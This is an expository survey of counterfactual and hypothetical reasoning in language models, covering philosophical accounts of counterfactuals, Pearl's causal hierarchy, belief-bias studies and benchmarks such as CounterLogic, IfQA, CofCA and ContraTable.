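# Counterfactual and Hypothetical Reasoning Failures in Language Models, and What They Show About Planning

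## What a counterfactual question asks of a language model

A counterfactual question supposes something false and asks what would follow if it were true. Asked "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", most people easily give the correct answer, Italy. Language models have often got such questions wrong. They revert to the real facts or apply the usual rules, and sometimes they drop the premise partway through an answer. Some researchers take these failures as evidence about whether language models plan and whether they represent the situations they write about.

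To answer "Italy", a model has to do four things. It has to accept, for the sake of the question, the premise that Paris is in Italy, and set aside the fact that Paris is in France. It also has to keep the rest of what it knows, including the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which the question never mentions. Then it has to combine that fact with the premise to derive the country. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) call setting aside the contradicted fact "contextual override" (override, for short) and continuing to use the unaffected facts "selective retrieval". They found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 weak at questions of this kind.

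A model that answers "France" has failed to override what it learned about where Paris is. A model that discarded everything it had learned about Paris would fail differently, because it could no longer connect the city to the tower. A model could also answer correctly by accident if it copied a country from the question, since Italy is the only one named. Yamin and colleagues guard against this with a companion question that moves New York to Canada and then asks about the Eiffel Tower. The premise is irrelevant there, so the correct answer is France, and a model that copies would answer "Canada".

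### Hypothetical and counterfactual premises

A hypothetical premise is a statement assumed for the sake of a question, whether or not it is true. A counterfactual premise is a hypothetical premise that is false. Two test items from Yamin and colleagues show the difference. In one, they tell the model that excessive rain causes a boy called Timmy to eat vegetables, and ask whether excessive rain improves Timmy's health. The model has learned nothing about Timmy, so it has little to set aside. In the other, they tell it that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and ask whether rain promotes the growth of cacti. This premise conflicts with what the model has learned about rain.

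Philosophers use the word "counterfactual" more loosely, for "if ... would" sentences in general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019). Some of these sentences have a true "if" part. For example, a doctor who says Jones would show exactly his present symptoms if he had taken arsenic may well be arguing that he took it. The narrower sense is the useful one for language models because much of the difficulty of these questions comes from the conflict with a stored fact.

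The meaning of a conditional also depends on its grammar, as in a much-discussed pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows, because Oswald acted alone. Judea Pearl's *Structural counterfactuals* (2013) explains the difference by what each sentence holds fixed. To judge the "didn't" sentence, we keep Kennedy's death as a known fact and look for another killer. To judge the "hadn't" sentence, we go back to before the shot and work out what would have happened without Oswald's part in it, leaving open whether Kennedy dies. *CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues), a benchmark on which language models rewrite short stories to fit a changed event, uses the same pair to distinguish two ways of handling a request. A model can write a story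 that typically goes with the changed event, or it can work out what the change would have done to this particular story.

### Closest worlds

This leaves open which facts a reasoner should keep. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1947 with the example of an unstruck match. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" relies on the match being dry and on there being oxygen in the room, so the reasoner keeps those facts. The reasoner has to drop the fact that the match did not light, though it is equally true. Goodman could not find a rule for deciding which facts to keep that did not itself rely on counterfactuals.

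In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the best-known account of what makes a counterfactual true. They order possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been, by how close each is to the actual world. In the usual simplified version, "if A were the case, C would be" is true when C holds in all the closest worlds where A holds. In the closest worlds where Paris is in Italy, the Eiffel Tower is still in Paris, so it is in Italy. The account also explains why adding to a premise can reverse the answer. A match lights in the closest worlds where someone strikes it, but not in the closest worlds where someone strikes it in a room without oxygen, which are further from the actual world.

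The weak point of this account is its reliance on closeness between worlds. Kit Fine objected in 1975 with the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war." Suppose that no nuclear war ever happens. A world in which Nixon presses the button and a short circuit stops the missiles is then far more like ours than a world in ruins, so the account seems to make an obviously true sentence false. Lewis replied by ranking the respects in which similarity counts. Avoiding even a small breach of natural law, such as the short circuit, ranked third of four, above approximate similarity in particular facts, which counted for little or nothing. But some counterfactuals do hold particular facts fixed. For example, you decline to bet on heads, the coin comes up heads, and a friend tells you that you would have won. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,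 Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases.

Context partly determines which facts to keep when answering a counterfactual question. In an example from W. V. Quine, Caesar is in command in the Korean War. He would use the atom bomb if the discussion is about his ruthlessness, or catapults if it is about the weapons he knew. Test questions for language models raise the same difficulty, because a counterfactual question has one right answer only if its readers agree on which facts to keep. They mostly agree on the Paris question, although a reader could object that an Italian Paris might never have built the tower.

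### Pearl's three levels and three steps

Pearl's own account uses mechanisms where Lewis used similarity. It starts from a structural model, a set of equations that each describe how the value of one variable is determined by other variables and by background conditions outside the model. To suppose that a variable had a different value, one replaces its equation with that value and leaves the other equations unchanged, which Pearl calls an intervention. This resolves Fine's example, because supposing that Nixon presses the button doesn't change the wiring, so the missiles launch.

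Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates partly with aspirin. Association concerns what we can infer from one observation about another, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Intervention concerns the effect of an action, such as whether taking aspirin will stop my headache. A counterfactual question, in Pearl's sense, is about a particular case in which something has already happened, such as whether the headache that stopped after I took aspirin would have stopped anyway. Questions about association and intervention can have very different answers. Seeing a stranger take aspirin is a reason to think they have a headache, even though aspirin doesn't cause headaches. The paper proves that data from one level almost always leave questions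 at higher levels undetermined.

Pearl's procedure for answering counterfactual questions has three steps: abduction, intervention (which Pearl calls "action") and prediction. For example, let Y = 2X + U, where U stands for everything else that affects Y and averages 0 across cases at every value of X. In one case we observe X = 1 and Y = 5. What would Y have been if X had been 4?

1. Abduction infers the unseen circumstances of this case from what we observed in it. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, U must be 3.
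2. Intervention sets X to 4 and leaves the equation for Y as it is.
3. Prediction computes the result with the inferred U. Y would have been 2 × 4 + 3 = 11.

A reasoner who skips abduction and assumes U is 0, its average, answers 8. That would be the average of Y if we set X to 4 in every case, but the question was about one case, and the reasoner has ignored the evidence about that case.

*Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives an example that shows how much abduction can matter. A student called Joe has values of 0.5 for time in an after-school programme (X), 1 for homework (H) and 1.5 for his exam score (Y), all measured in standard deviations above the mean. Exam scores follow Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U, where U covers whatever else affects a student's score. Joe's U is therefore 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. If he had doubled his homework to H = 2, he would have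 scored 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9. Without abduction, Joe's U is left out and the prediction is 1.15, which is lower than his actual score and wrongly implies that doubling his homework would have hurt him.

No number of experiments can replace the step of inferring hidden facts from what actually happened. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) describes a game in which a player guesses the toss of a fair coin, winning a dollar if right and losing one if wrong. In repeated trials, guessing heads and guessing tails each win half the time, so neither guess is better. Yet a player who has just won can say with certainty that the other guess would have lost, because they can infer from the win how the coin fell.

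In *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, Pearl (2017) gives a general form of a shortcut for linear models, which is to add the effect of the change in X to the observed outcome. In the numerical example this gives 5 + 2 × (4 − 1) = 11, without using U. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) train small networks on problems of this form and note that, for a broad class of equations, the counterfactual answer is a transformation of values already in the prompt. A correct 11 is therefore evidence that a model used what it was told about the case, but weaker evidence that it worked out U as a separate quantity.

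The Paris question and the numerical one are difficult for different reasons. The numerical question is difficult because it requires abduction, although the prompt contains every number the model needs and Y = 2X + U doesn't conflict with anything it has learned. The Paris question requires hardly any abduction, but the model must override one stored fact while still using another. A model could be good at either question and poor at the other.

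### How language models are trained

A language model is a large neural network that assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. It writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first pretrain the network by running it over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the words that actually came next become more probable. Text about Paris often mentions France, so a network whose weights reflect this predicts better. Parametric knowledge is what a model has learned in training and stores in its weights, as opposed to the information in the prompt, the text a user supplies.

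A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it answers, so a premise in the prompt cannot erase a stored fact. Whatever in the weights ties Paris to France is still there while the model works on the Paris question, and the model has to override it while processing that one prompt.

Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences between answers, from another model, or from an automatic check, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct.

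Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The model predicts each new word from the text so far, including its own writing, so once it has written "U = 3" it can use that line later instead of doing the whole calculation at once. At first, users got chains of thought by asking for them in the prompt. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) is not a reasoning model, but GPT-5 (2025) is one in its "Thinking" mode. Many of the best-known counterfactual failures come from models without this training, so readers need to know a model's name and date to interpret its score.

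### Planning and world models

Planning is choosing what to do or say now based on the results expected later. A world model is an internal representation of a situation and how it changes, which can be used to predict the results of different actions.

Both seem to involve "what if" questions because an agent can take only one of the options it compares. A driver choosing between two roads has to work out where each would lead, even though she will take only one. In the rule for rational choice that Pearl sets out in the 2013 paper, an agent weights the value of each possible outcome by the probability that it would follow if the agent took a given action, and picks the action with the highest total. A world model would supply those probabilities. The premises are hypothetical and mostly concern the future ("suppose I take the left road"), so they need not contradict anything the agent knows.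 In Pearl's scheme, they normally belong to the level of intervention.

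## Accepting a premise the model knows to be false

Researchers use sentence completions and short arguments to test whether a model can reason from a premise it knows to be false. The premises in these tests determine the answer, and the model needs few other facts.

A model can get these right without accepting the premise, just as it can by copying on the Paris question. The word "vegetarians" makes "cabbages" more likely in nearly any text, hypothetical or not. A good test therefore needs a version in which accepting the premise leads to a different answer from the one its wording makes likely.

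### Following a premise or echoing its words

Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) built such a test in *Counterfactual reasoning: Testing language models' understanding of hypothetical scenarios*. They tested GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa, MPNet and a version of GPT-3, all released by 2022 and now of historical interest. In one item, they gave each model the text "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with" and compared the probabilities it assigned to "fish" and "cabbages". They used 128 items from an earlier psychology experiment and generated 10,720 more.

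On the generated items, GPT-3 preferred the word that fitted the false premise 71.3% of the time. When the opening was factual ("Because cats are carnivores"), it preferred that same word (here, "cabbages") in only 2.5% of items. A false premise could apparently override facts GPT-3 had learned, such as what cats eat.

The researchers then kept the opening about vegetarian cats but began the next sentence with "In reality, families feed cats with". The right word is now "fish", but a model that responds only to the word "vegetarians" will still prefer "cabbages". GPT-3's preference for "cabbages" and its equivalents dropped to 28.0%. The other models' preferences changed little. They fell from 53.7% to 51.9% for GPT-2, from 61.4% to 57.3% for RoBERTa and from 66.9% to 58.1% for MPNet, and rose from 34.2% to 39.4% for BERT. These four models seem to have relied mostly on word association.

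GPT-3 relied on it too, though less. On the items from the psychology experiment, "In reality" lowered GPT-3's preference for the premise's word from 68.8% to 56.2%, so it still chose the wrong word more often than not. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 did better on the generated items partly because the misleading word was further from the blank.

Another of their experiments replaced "cats" with "pets", so that knowledge about cats could not help. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they are not, so "In fact, people feed the pets with" should end in "fish". After "Because the pets are vegetarians", it should end in "cabbages". GPT-3 preferred "fish" in 47.6% of the "if" items and 32.2% of the "because" items, so the grammar made some difference. In a follow-up on a subset of similar items, adding "rather than meat" to the opening raised the preference for "fish" to nearly equal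 rates of 48.5% and 47.0%. The associated word "meat" had more effect than whether the opening supposed or asserted that the pets were vegetarians.

### Belief bias in people and models

People also find it hard to reason from premises they disbelieve. Psychologists study this with syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid, although its conclusion is false. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

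Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new problems of this kind to both people and language models. Their results cover models up to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, both from before 2024. One of their pairs has the same invalid form twice:

- All students read. Some people who read also write essays. Therefore some students write essays.
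- All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.

People are much more likely to call the essay argument valid. The models had the same bias, and all of them were more accurate when belief and logic gave the same answer. For people and most models, the effect came mostly from calling an argument valid because its conclusion was believable. They were usually better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable.

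An easier task in the same study was closer to simply accepting a premise. Given "If puddles are bigger than seas, then", people and models had to choose between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". Both groups did well, and the researchers detected no significant effect of belief on accuracy. Copying "bigger" from the premise would have led to the wrong choice here, so copying does not explain the result. Even these older models could draw a one-step inference from an absurd premise. Belief interfered more when the reasoning was harder.

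### CounterLogic

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, measured this interference across nine forms of argument. Their benchmark, CounterLogic, has 1,800 problems, 200 for each form. They wrote true and false statements about nested categories, such as Siamese cats within cats within felines ("All cats are felines", "Some cats are not felines"), and used them to fill in the argument forms. Half the arguments of each form are valid and, independently of validity, half agree with common knowledge and half conflict with it.

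The simplest form is modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q). Another is disjunctive syllogism (P or Q; not P; therefore Q). In the dataset's vocabulary, a conflicting example would be "Either no pines are trees or all vehicles are cars. Some pines are trees. Therefore all vehicles are cars." GPT-4o rewrote the arguments as ordinary questions so that models could not rely on recognising the textbook pattern.

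The researchers tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 on CounterLogic and five other datasets, asking for a chain of thought and telling the models to ignore whether the premises were true. Average accuracy was 72% where the content agreed with common knowledge and 58% where it conflicted. The drop of 14 percentage points is a counterfactual gap, the loss of accuracy from a factual version of a task to a matched counterfactual one. (One of the other datasets is FOLIO, a set of logic problems on which false premises also lower accuracy.)

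In CounterLogic, longer chains of deductions did not noticeably widen the gap. The form of the argument mattered much more. The gap was small for modus ponens but over 30 points for disjunctive syllogism and destructive dilemma, which both involve negation. Destructive dilemma reasons from "if P then Q", "if R then S" and "not Q or not S" to "not P or not R".

Joishy and colleagues attribute the gap to a failure of "belief inhibition", in which the models can do the logic but cannot suppress knowledge that contradicts the premises. They propose a two-turn prompt called Flag & Reason. The model first labels the conclusion as factually correct or incorrect, then judges whether it follows from the premises. This cut the average gap from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. Putting both requests in a single prompt brought no improvement. The researchers think the separate first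 answer helps the model keep its knowledge apart from the rules of the exercise.

### How much of the gap is a failure to set beliefs aside?

Averaging the scores that Joishy and colleagues list for each model gives a gap between believable and conflicting items of only about 4 points on CounterLogic, the dataset they designed for the purpose. The gap is about 27 points on a separate set of syllogisms about similar nested categories. If models were generally unable to suppress knowledge about cats and vehicles, both datasets should have shown a large gap. The CounterLogic average also includes the two forms with gaps above 30 points. If all nine forms count equally, models must have done slightly better, on average, on conflicting items than on believable ones across the other seven.

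The remaining four datasets are harder to interpret because they did not label which items conflict with common knowledge. The researchers asked the models whether each conclusion was factual and used the answers as labels. On KNOT, a reading test that supplies two of the six datasets, these labels produced about one agreeing item for every fifteen conflicting ones, so the accuracy on agreeing items is based on few cases.

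A more basic problem is that the 72% and 58% come only from valid arguments, for which the correct verdict is always "yes". A model that ignored the premises and said "yes" to 72% of believable conclusions and 58% of unbelievable ones would get the same scores without doing any logic. Only its results on invalid arguments would reveal this, because there it would do worse on the believable conclusions. The models in the study were clearly doing some logic, but the size of the gap doesn't show how much of it came from faulty reasoning and how much from a preference for believable answers. Joishy and colleagues measured that preference separately and found that models said "yes" considerably more often to believable conclusions.

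*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) is more informative because it reports results for all four combinations of validity and believability. It covers two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-32B (2024) and Qwen3-14B (2025), with and without a chain of thought.

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, direct answer | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
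|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

When answering directly, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 100% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 60.9% of those with unbelievable ones, a gap of 39 points. It also accepted more invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable, 32.5% compared with 2.0%. The difference between its acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments was 67.5 points with believable conclusions and 59 points with unbelievable ones. Believability therefore mostly changed how often the model answered "valid" and had less effect on how well it distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones.

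Psychologists have had the same dispute about people. In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that human belief bias is a response bias, meaning that it shifts which answer people are inclined to give without reducing their ability to reason. They also criticised measures that subtract one acceptance rate from another. The comparison above does this, so the figures for Qwen2.5-32B are only a rough guide. SemEval's Task 11, a 2026 competition on syllogisms, scores entries both for differences between believable and unbelievable conclusions and for a general lean towards "valid" or "invalid".

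Bertolazzi and colleagues also averaged the models' internal activations just before they answered "valid" and subtracted the average for "invalid". They did the same for judgements of whether a statement was true. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Directions from two unrelated yes-or-no tasks had little similarity to the validity direction. Adding the truth direction to the activations could flip a model's verdict on validity. This suggests that the models partly conflate validity with truth, which is a different fault from distinguishing the two but failing to suppress a belief. Conflation can't be the whole explanation, though, because when the models wrote a chain of thought, the bias mostly went away while the two directions stayed about as similar.

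The Flag & Reason results fit either account, since asking about truth first might help a model suppress its belief or might only make clear that truth and validity are separate questions. The benefit also varied by dataset. Going by the model-by-model scores, the gap fell from about 27 points to 11 on the syllogisms and from about 18 to 1 on LogicBench, a set of mixed logic problems. It changed by little more than a point on each of the other four datasets. Some of the LogicBench change came from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, overcorrecting. Its accuracy on valid arguments rose from 57.9% to 87.6% when the conclusions were unbelievable but fell from 62.5% to 42.7% when they were believable.

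### Belief bias in reasoning models

Reasoning models already had much less of this bias in early 2025. On the syllogisms where Joishy and colleagues found the largest gap, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 89.7% on both believable and unbelievable conclusions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.6% on believable conclusions and 97.6% on unbelievable ones. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 97.4% and 76.1%, and the small Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.9% and 28.0%.

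*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and measured how much more accurate each model was when belief and logic agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6, all of which were at least 99% accurate overall. It reached 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

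One reasoning model, Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, seems to be an exception, with a difference of 28 points. The design of the test explains this result better than belief bias does. Three-quarters of the syllogisms have unbelievable or nonsense conclusions, and Poddar and colleagues put both in the same category. As a result, most of the problems they count as agreeing are invalid, and most of those they count as conflicting are valid. From the totals they give, a model that always answered "invalid" would get 78% of the agreeing problems right and 26% of the conflicting ones, an apparent belief bias of 52 points. Qwen3-Next Thinking recognised only 42.8% of valid arguments and hardly ever accepted an invalid one. This reluctance to call arguments valid is a fault, but it would produce a difference of about 30 points by itself, so the 28-point difference isn't evidence that the model's beliefs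 interfered.

Written reasoning probably helps because it lets the premises outweigh the first answer that comes from training. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in small networks trained for the study. The networks saw one ordering of items very often in training and then received premises that reversed it, much as "trucks are larger than windmills" reverses the usual order. When a network answered at once about items that were not neighbours in the ordering, it agreed with the premises less often than chance, because it followed the ordering it had learned. When it could work through the premises step by step, it increasingly gave the answer that followed from them. It needed more steps when the two items were further apart.

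Asking a model to think step by step is not always enough if the model has had no special training. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes chains of thought that defend the biased answer. In one, a model accepts an invalid argument for "No birds are cows", apparently because the conclusion is true. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), a study of how well models judge the effects of policies, chain of thought multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 in general but only by about 5 when the true result was counter-intuitive. Models were right only 39% of the time about one such result, from a well-known experiment on fines for collecting children late from daycare. These questions are about real findings, not suppositions, but the difficulty is similar because the expected answer is wrong.

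Training for long reasoning seems to help with revising conclusions as well. *DERELAB* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models update a conclusion when new information goes against it. It found a significant bias towards the earlier belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Turning on extended thinking suppressed that bias in Qwen3-32B.

### Disputing the premise, or using its falsity

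A model can also fail by not supposing the premise at all. Joishy and colleagues gave a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs the premises that if all cars are vehicles then all aircraft are planes, and that some aircraft are not planes. It follows that some cars are not vehicles. Asked whether any cars aren't vehicles, the model answered "no", reasoning that facts about aircraft don't affect how cars are classified. When the researchers swapped "cars" and "vehicles", so that the conclusion became the true statement that some vehicles are not cars, the same model answered "yes". The researchers also report that models sometimes write explanations of the form "although the premises state X, we know Y".

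These are individual cases. The benchmarks above score only the final answer, so they do not show how many wrong answers come from disputing the premise and how many come from errors in logic.

Disputing a false statement is often the right response, such as when a user asserts that the Eiffel Tower is in London. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models correct such mistakes ambiguously and ineffectively. But a user who writes "suppose the Eiffel Tower were in London" has made no mistake to correct. A model has to use small cues in the wording to tell these cases apart, and training that rewards factual answers might push it towards correcting both.

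Recent reasoning models avoid the supposition in a different way. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models to judge arguments such as one that goes from the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5 to the conclusion that "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". Most people would reject this argument because arithmetic has nothing to do with the car, but it is valid in classical logic, where "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. The reasoning models accepted such arguments almost every time. One Qwen3 model, told that the Eiffel Tower is not in London, used a truth table to conclude that if it is in London, then Socrates was born in Greece.

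By this rule, a false premise makes every conditional that starts from it true. "If Paris is in Italy, the Eiffel Tower is in Peru" would be true, and so would the same sentence ending in "Italy". A model that applied the rule to counterfactual questions would never need to imagine the situation, because the false premise would be enough to make the conditional true. The experiment doesn't show that models do this when a user asks them to suppose something. It used "if 2 + 2 equals 5" rather than "if 2 + 2 equalled 5", and asking whether a conclusion follows encourages the textbook reading. The models without reasoning training also rejected fewer than half of these arguments.

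When Ozeki and colleagues told the models to judge by plausibility, relevance and common sense, all the models' answers moved closer to everyday judgement. But on arguments where everyday judgement and formal logic disagree, the answers from OpenAI's two gpt-oss models still matched formal logic about as often as everyday judgement.

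## Combining a false premise with facts that still hold

The arguments about cats and vehicles contained nearly everything a model needed to judge them. To answer the Paris question, a model must override some stored facts and retrieve others, and the question doesn't indicate which.

### The Paris question in two hops

Researchers call each step from one fact to the next a "hop". The Paris question has two. On the first, the model has to recall from memory that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. On the second, it should use the premise that Paris is in Italy instead of the stored fact that Paris is in France.

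A model can't answer all these questions correctly by always favoring the prompt or always favoring its memory. A model that relied only on the prompt could at best copy a place from the premise, because the prompt doesn't say where the tower is. This table compares copying with answering from memory on the Paris question, Yamin and colleagues' companion question about New York, and a variant that changes the tower's city.

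| Premise, followed by "in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" | Answer from memory alone | Answer copied from the premise | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Paris were in Italy | France | Italy | Italy |
| If New York were in Canada | France | Canada | France |
| If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome | France | Rome (not a country) | Italy |

Neither "Paris is in Italy" nor "New York is in Canada" mentions the tower, so the wording doesn't show which premise affects the answer. The model has to retrieve the fact that the tower is in Paris before it can identify which other fact to override. A chain of thought lets the model write down the tower's city and compare it with the premise.

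Yamin and colleagues call the two opposite errors "context-ignoring" (answering as if the premise were absent) and "context-overfitting" (applying the premise where it is irrelevant). Fixing one error can cause the other. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B further on counterfactual questions, it got worse at questions with irrelevant premises. Small networks they trained from scratch learned to repeat whatever the premise named.

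### GPT-4o and GPT-5 on cause and effect

In the same paper, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) with yes-or-no questions about causes. Each prompt tells the model to assume that one event causes another, then asks about a further pair of events. The premise can relate to the model's knowledge in four ways:

- It can reinforce what the model already believes, for example that obesity harms the heart.
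- It can add something new, like the premise about Timmy and his vegetables.
- It can contradict what the model believes, like the premise about rain and deserts.
- It can be irrelevant, such as a premise about rain and flooding before a question about crops and the food supply.

Accuracy was at least 90% with reinforcing premises but fell to near 50%, or chance level, with contradicting ones. Asking for a chain of thought did not solve the problem. The models' main error appears to be ignoring the premise.

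The questions themselves are a reason for doubt. A language model wrote the chains of events behind them. It was told to write an event's usual effect or the opposite (one example was obesity leading to weight loss), and then further effects of that result. The chain determines the correct answer, even if a careful reader would disagree.

The intended answer to the question about rain and cacti is "yes", because the deserts would expand and cacti grow in deserts. But too much water kills cacti, and the premise doesn't change that. A reader who keeps this fact and answers "no" has accepted the premise and reasoned sensibly from it. Another reader might answer "yes" without using the premise, since cacti need some rain. Neither answer shows whether the reader overrode any prior knowledge. As *The Illusion of What If* (2026) points out, open-ended counterfactual questions can leave so much unspecified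 that several outcomes are plausible.

The prompt makes this worse because it asks whether one event "logically" causes another and, in the version without a chain of thought, invites the model to extrapolate beyond the context it was given. Yamin and colleagues report no human baseline, so we can't tell how often people would give the intended answers.

Some of the large gap between 90% and 50% probably reflects a failure to override common knowledge. However, contradicting common knowledge also makes these questions ambiguous, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. By early 2025, reasoning models had little trouble with syllogisms that had absurd premises but indisputable answers. It would be odd if a short causal chain with equally clear answers reduced GPT-5 to guessing.

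### Earlier tests with checkable answers

*IfQA* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a forerunner of this work, used questions whose answers are easier to check. It contains more than 3,800 "if" questions, which crowdworkers wrote mostly from Wikipedia passages. One asks which mountain would be the highest in the world if movements of the earth's crust lowered Mount Everest by 300 metres. The model has to recall Everest's height (8,848 metres) and subtract 300 to get 8,548. It then has to recall K2's height, which the premise doesn't change (8,611 metres), and conclude that K2 would be the highest.

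GPT-3 with a chain of thought gave exactly the expected answer to 27.4% of the questions, and a system trained to search Wikipedia and read what it found did so for 36.2%. These scores are outdated, and even at the time they reflected several problems at once. Standard search methods failed to find the right passage for nearly 35% of the questions. Every question was counterfactual, so there were no matched factual versions for calculating a counterfactual gap. Yu and colleagues accepted more than one answer for 11.2% of the questions.

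*CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on factual questions with their scores on questions about Wikipedia passages in which names and other key information had been altered. GPT-4 scored 69.9% on HotpotQA, an established set of factual questions, and 53.1%, 44.5% and 42.3% on questions about the altered passages that took two, three and four hops to answer. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 72.2% on HotpotQA and 59.4%, 52.3% and 50.7% on the altered passages.

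But the factual and altered passages came with different questions, and those on the altered passages may have been harder. Wu and colleagues also made a closer comparison, using two-hop questions on altered passages from HotpotQA itself. GPT-4 lost 5.7 points when they replaced names and key terms, and another 2.1 points when they paraphrased the result, which should not have changed any facts. Some of the drop therefore came from the rewriting rather than from a conflict with memory.

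*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) kept the original questions and replaced the whole chain of facts in the supporting passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 59.1% to 50.9%, and that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell from 35.0% to 24.8%. A language model rewrote these passages too, so rewriting mistakes may account for part of the drop.

CofCA and CRiT-QA offer better control, but their prompts contain all the facts the model needs. They measure whether a model overrides its memory over several steps. They barely test selective retrieval, because the model never has to recall an unstated fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location. The same is true of the two more recent benchmarks below.

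### An altered football database

In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) present ContraTable, a benchmark of 214 pairs of questions about a football database. One question in each pair is about the real tables of players, clubs, countries and transfers, and the other is about a copy with false values. The copy has the wrong capitals and continents for countries, the wrong stadiums for clubs, and the wrong citizenship and dates of birth for players, but the transfer records and the links between tables are unchanged.

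Of the 214 questions, 61 are lookups that need only one row of one table. Another 79 need a join, where the model has to follow a link between tables, such as from a player to the player's country. The remaining 74 are temporal questions, where the model has to work out which rows matter, for example by finding a club's latest transfer before a certain date. The table gives accuracy on the real database, then on the altered one.

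| Accuracy (%), real / altered | Lookup | Join | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 / 100.0 | 94.9 / 88.6 | 94.6 / 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0 / 100.0 | 94.9 / 84.8 | 77.0 / 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 / 96.7 | 89.9 / 69.6 | 66.2 / 55.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 96.7 / 98.4 | 92.4 / 72.2 | 59.5 / 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 / 68.9 | 78.5 / 35.4 | 40.5 / 31.1 |

GPT-5.4-Mini's gap grew from 0 points on lookups to 10.1 on joins and 18.9 on temporal questions. Wang and Liu conclude that models fall back on familiar knowledge as the reasoning gets harder. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost only 5.4 points on the temporal questions, or four questions out of 74.

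The other three models in the table had their largest gap on joins. Wang and Liu point out that a weak model has less accuracy to lose on the hardest questions. That explains Llama's result better than Qwen's, since Qwen still got two-thirds of the temporal questions right on the real database. Another possible reason is that temporal questions rely on the transfer records, which are the same in both databases, so an altered value may affect the answers less often.

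The conditions were also fairly unfavourable. The models were all small, and Wang and Liu did not tell them that the data might be false. They did tell the models to use only the tables, but asked for the answer first and then a brief explanation. A model that did no private reasoning therefore had to answer before writing out any steps.

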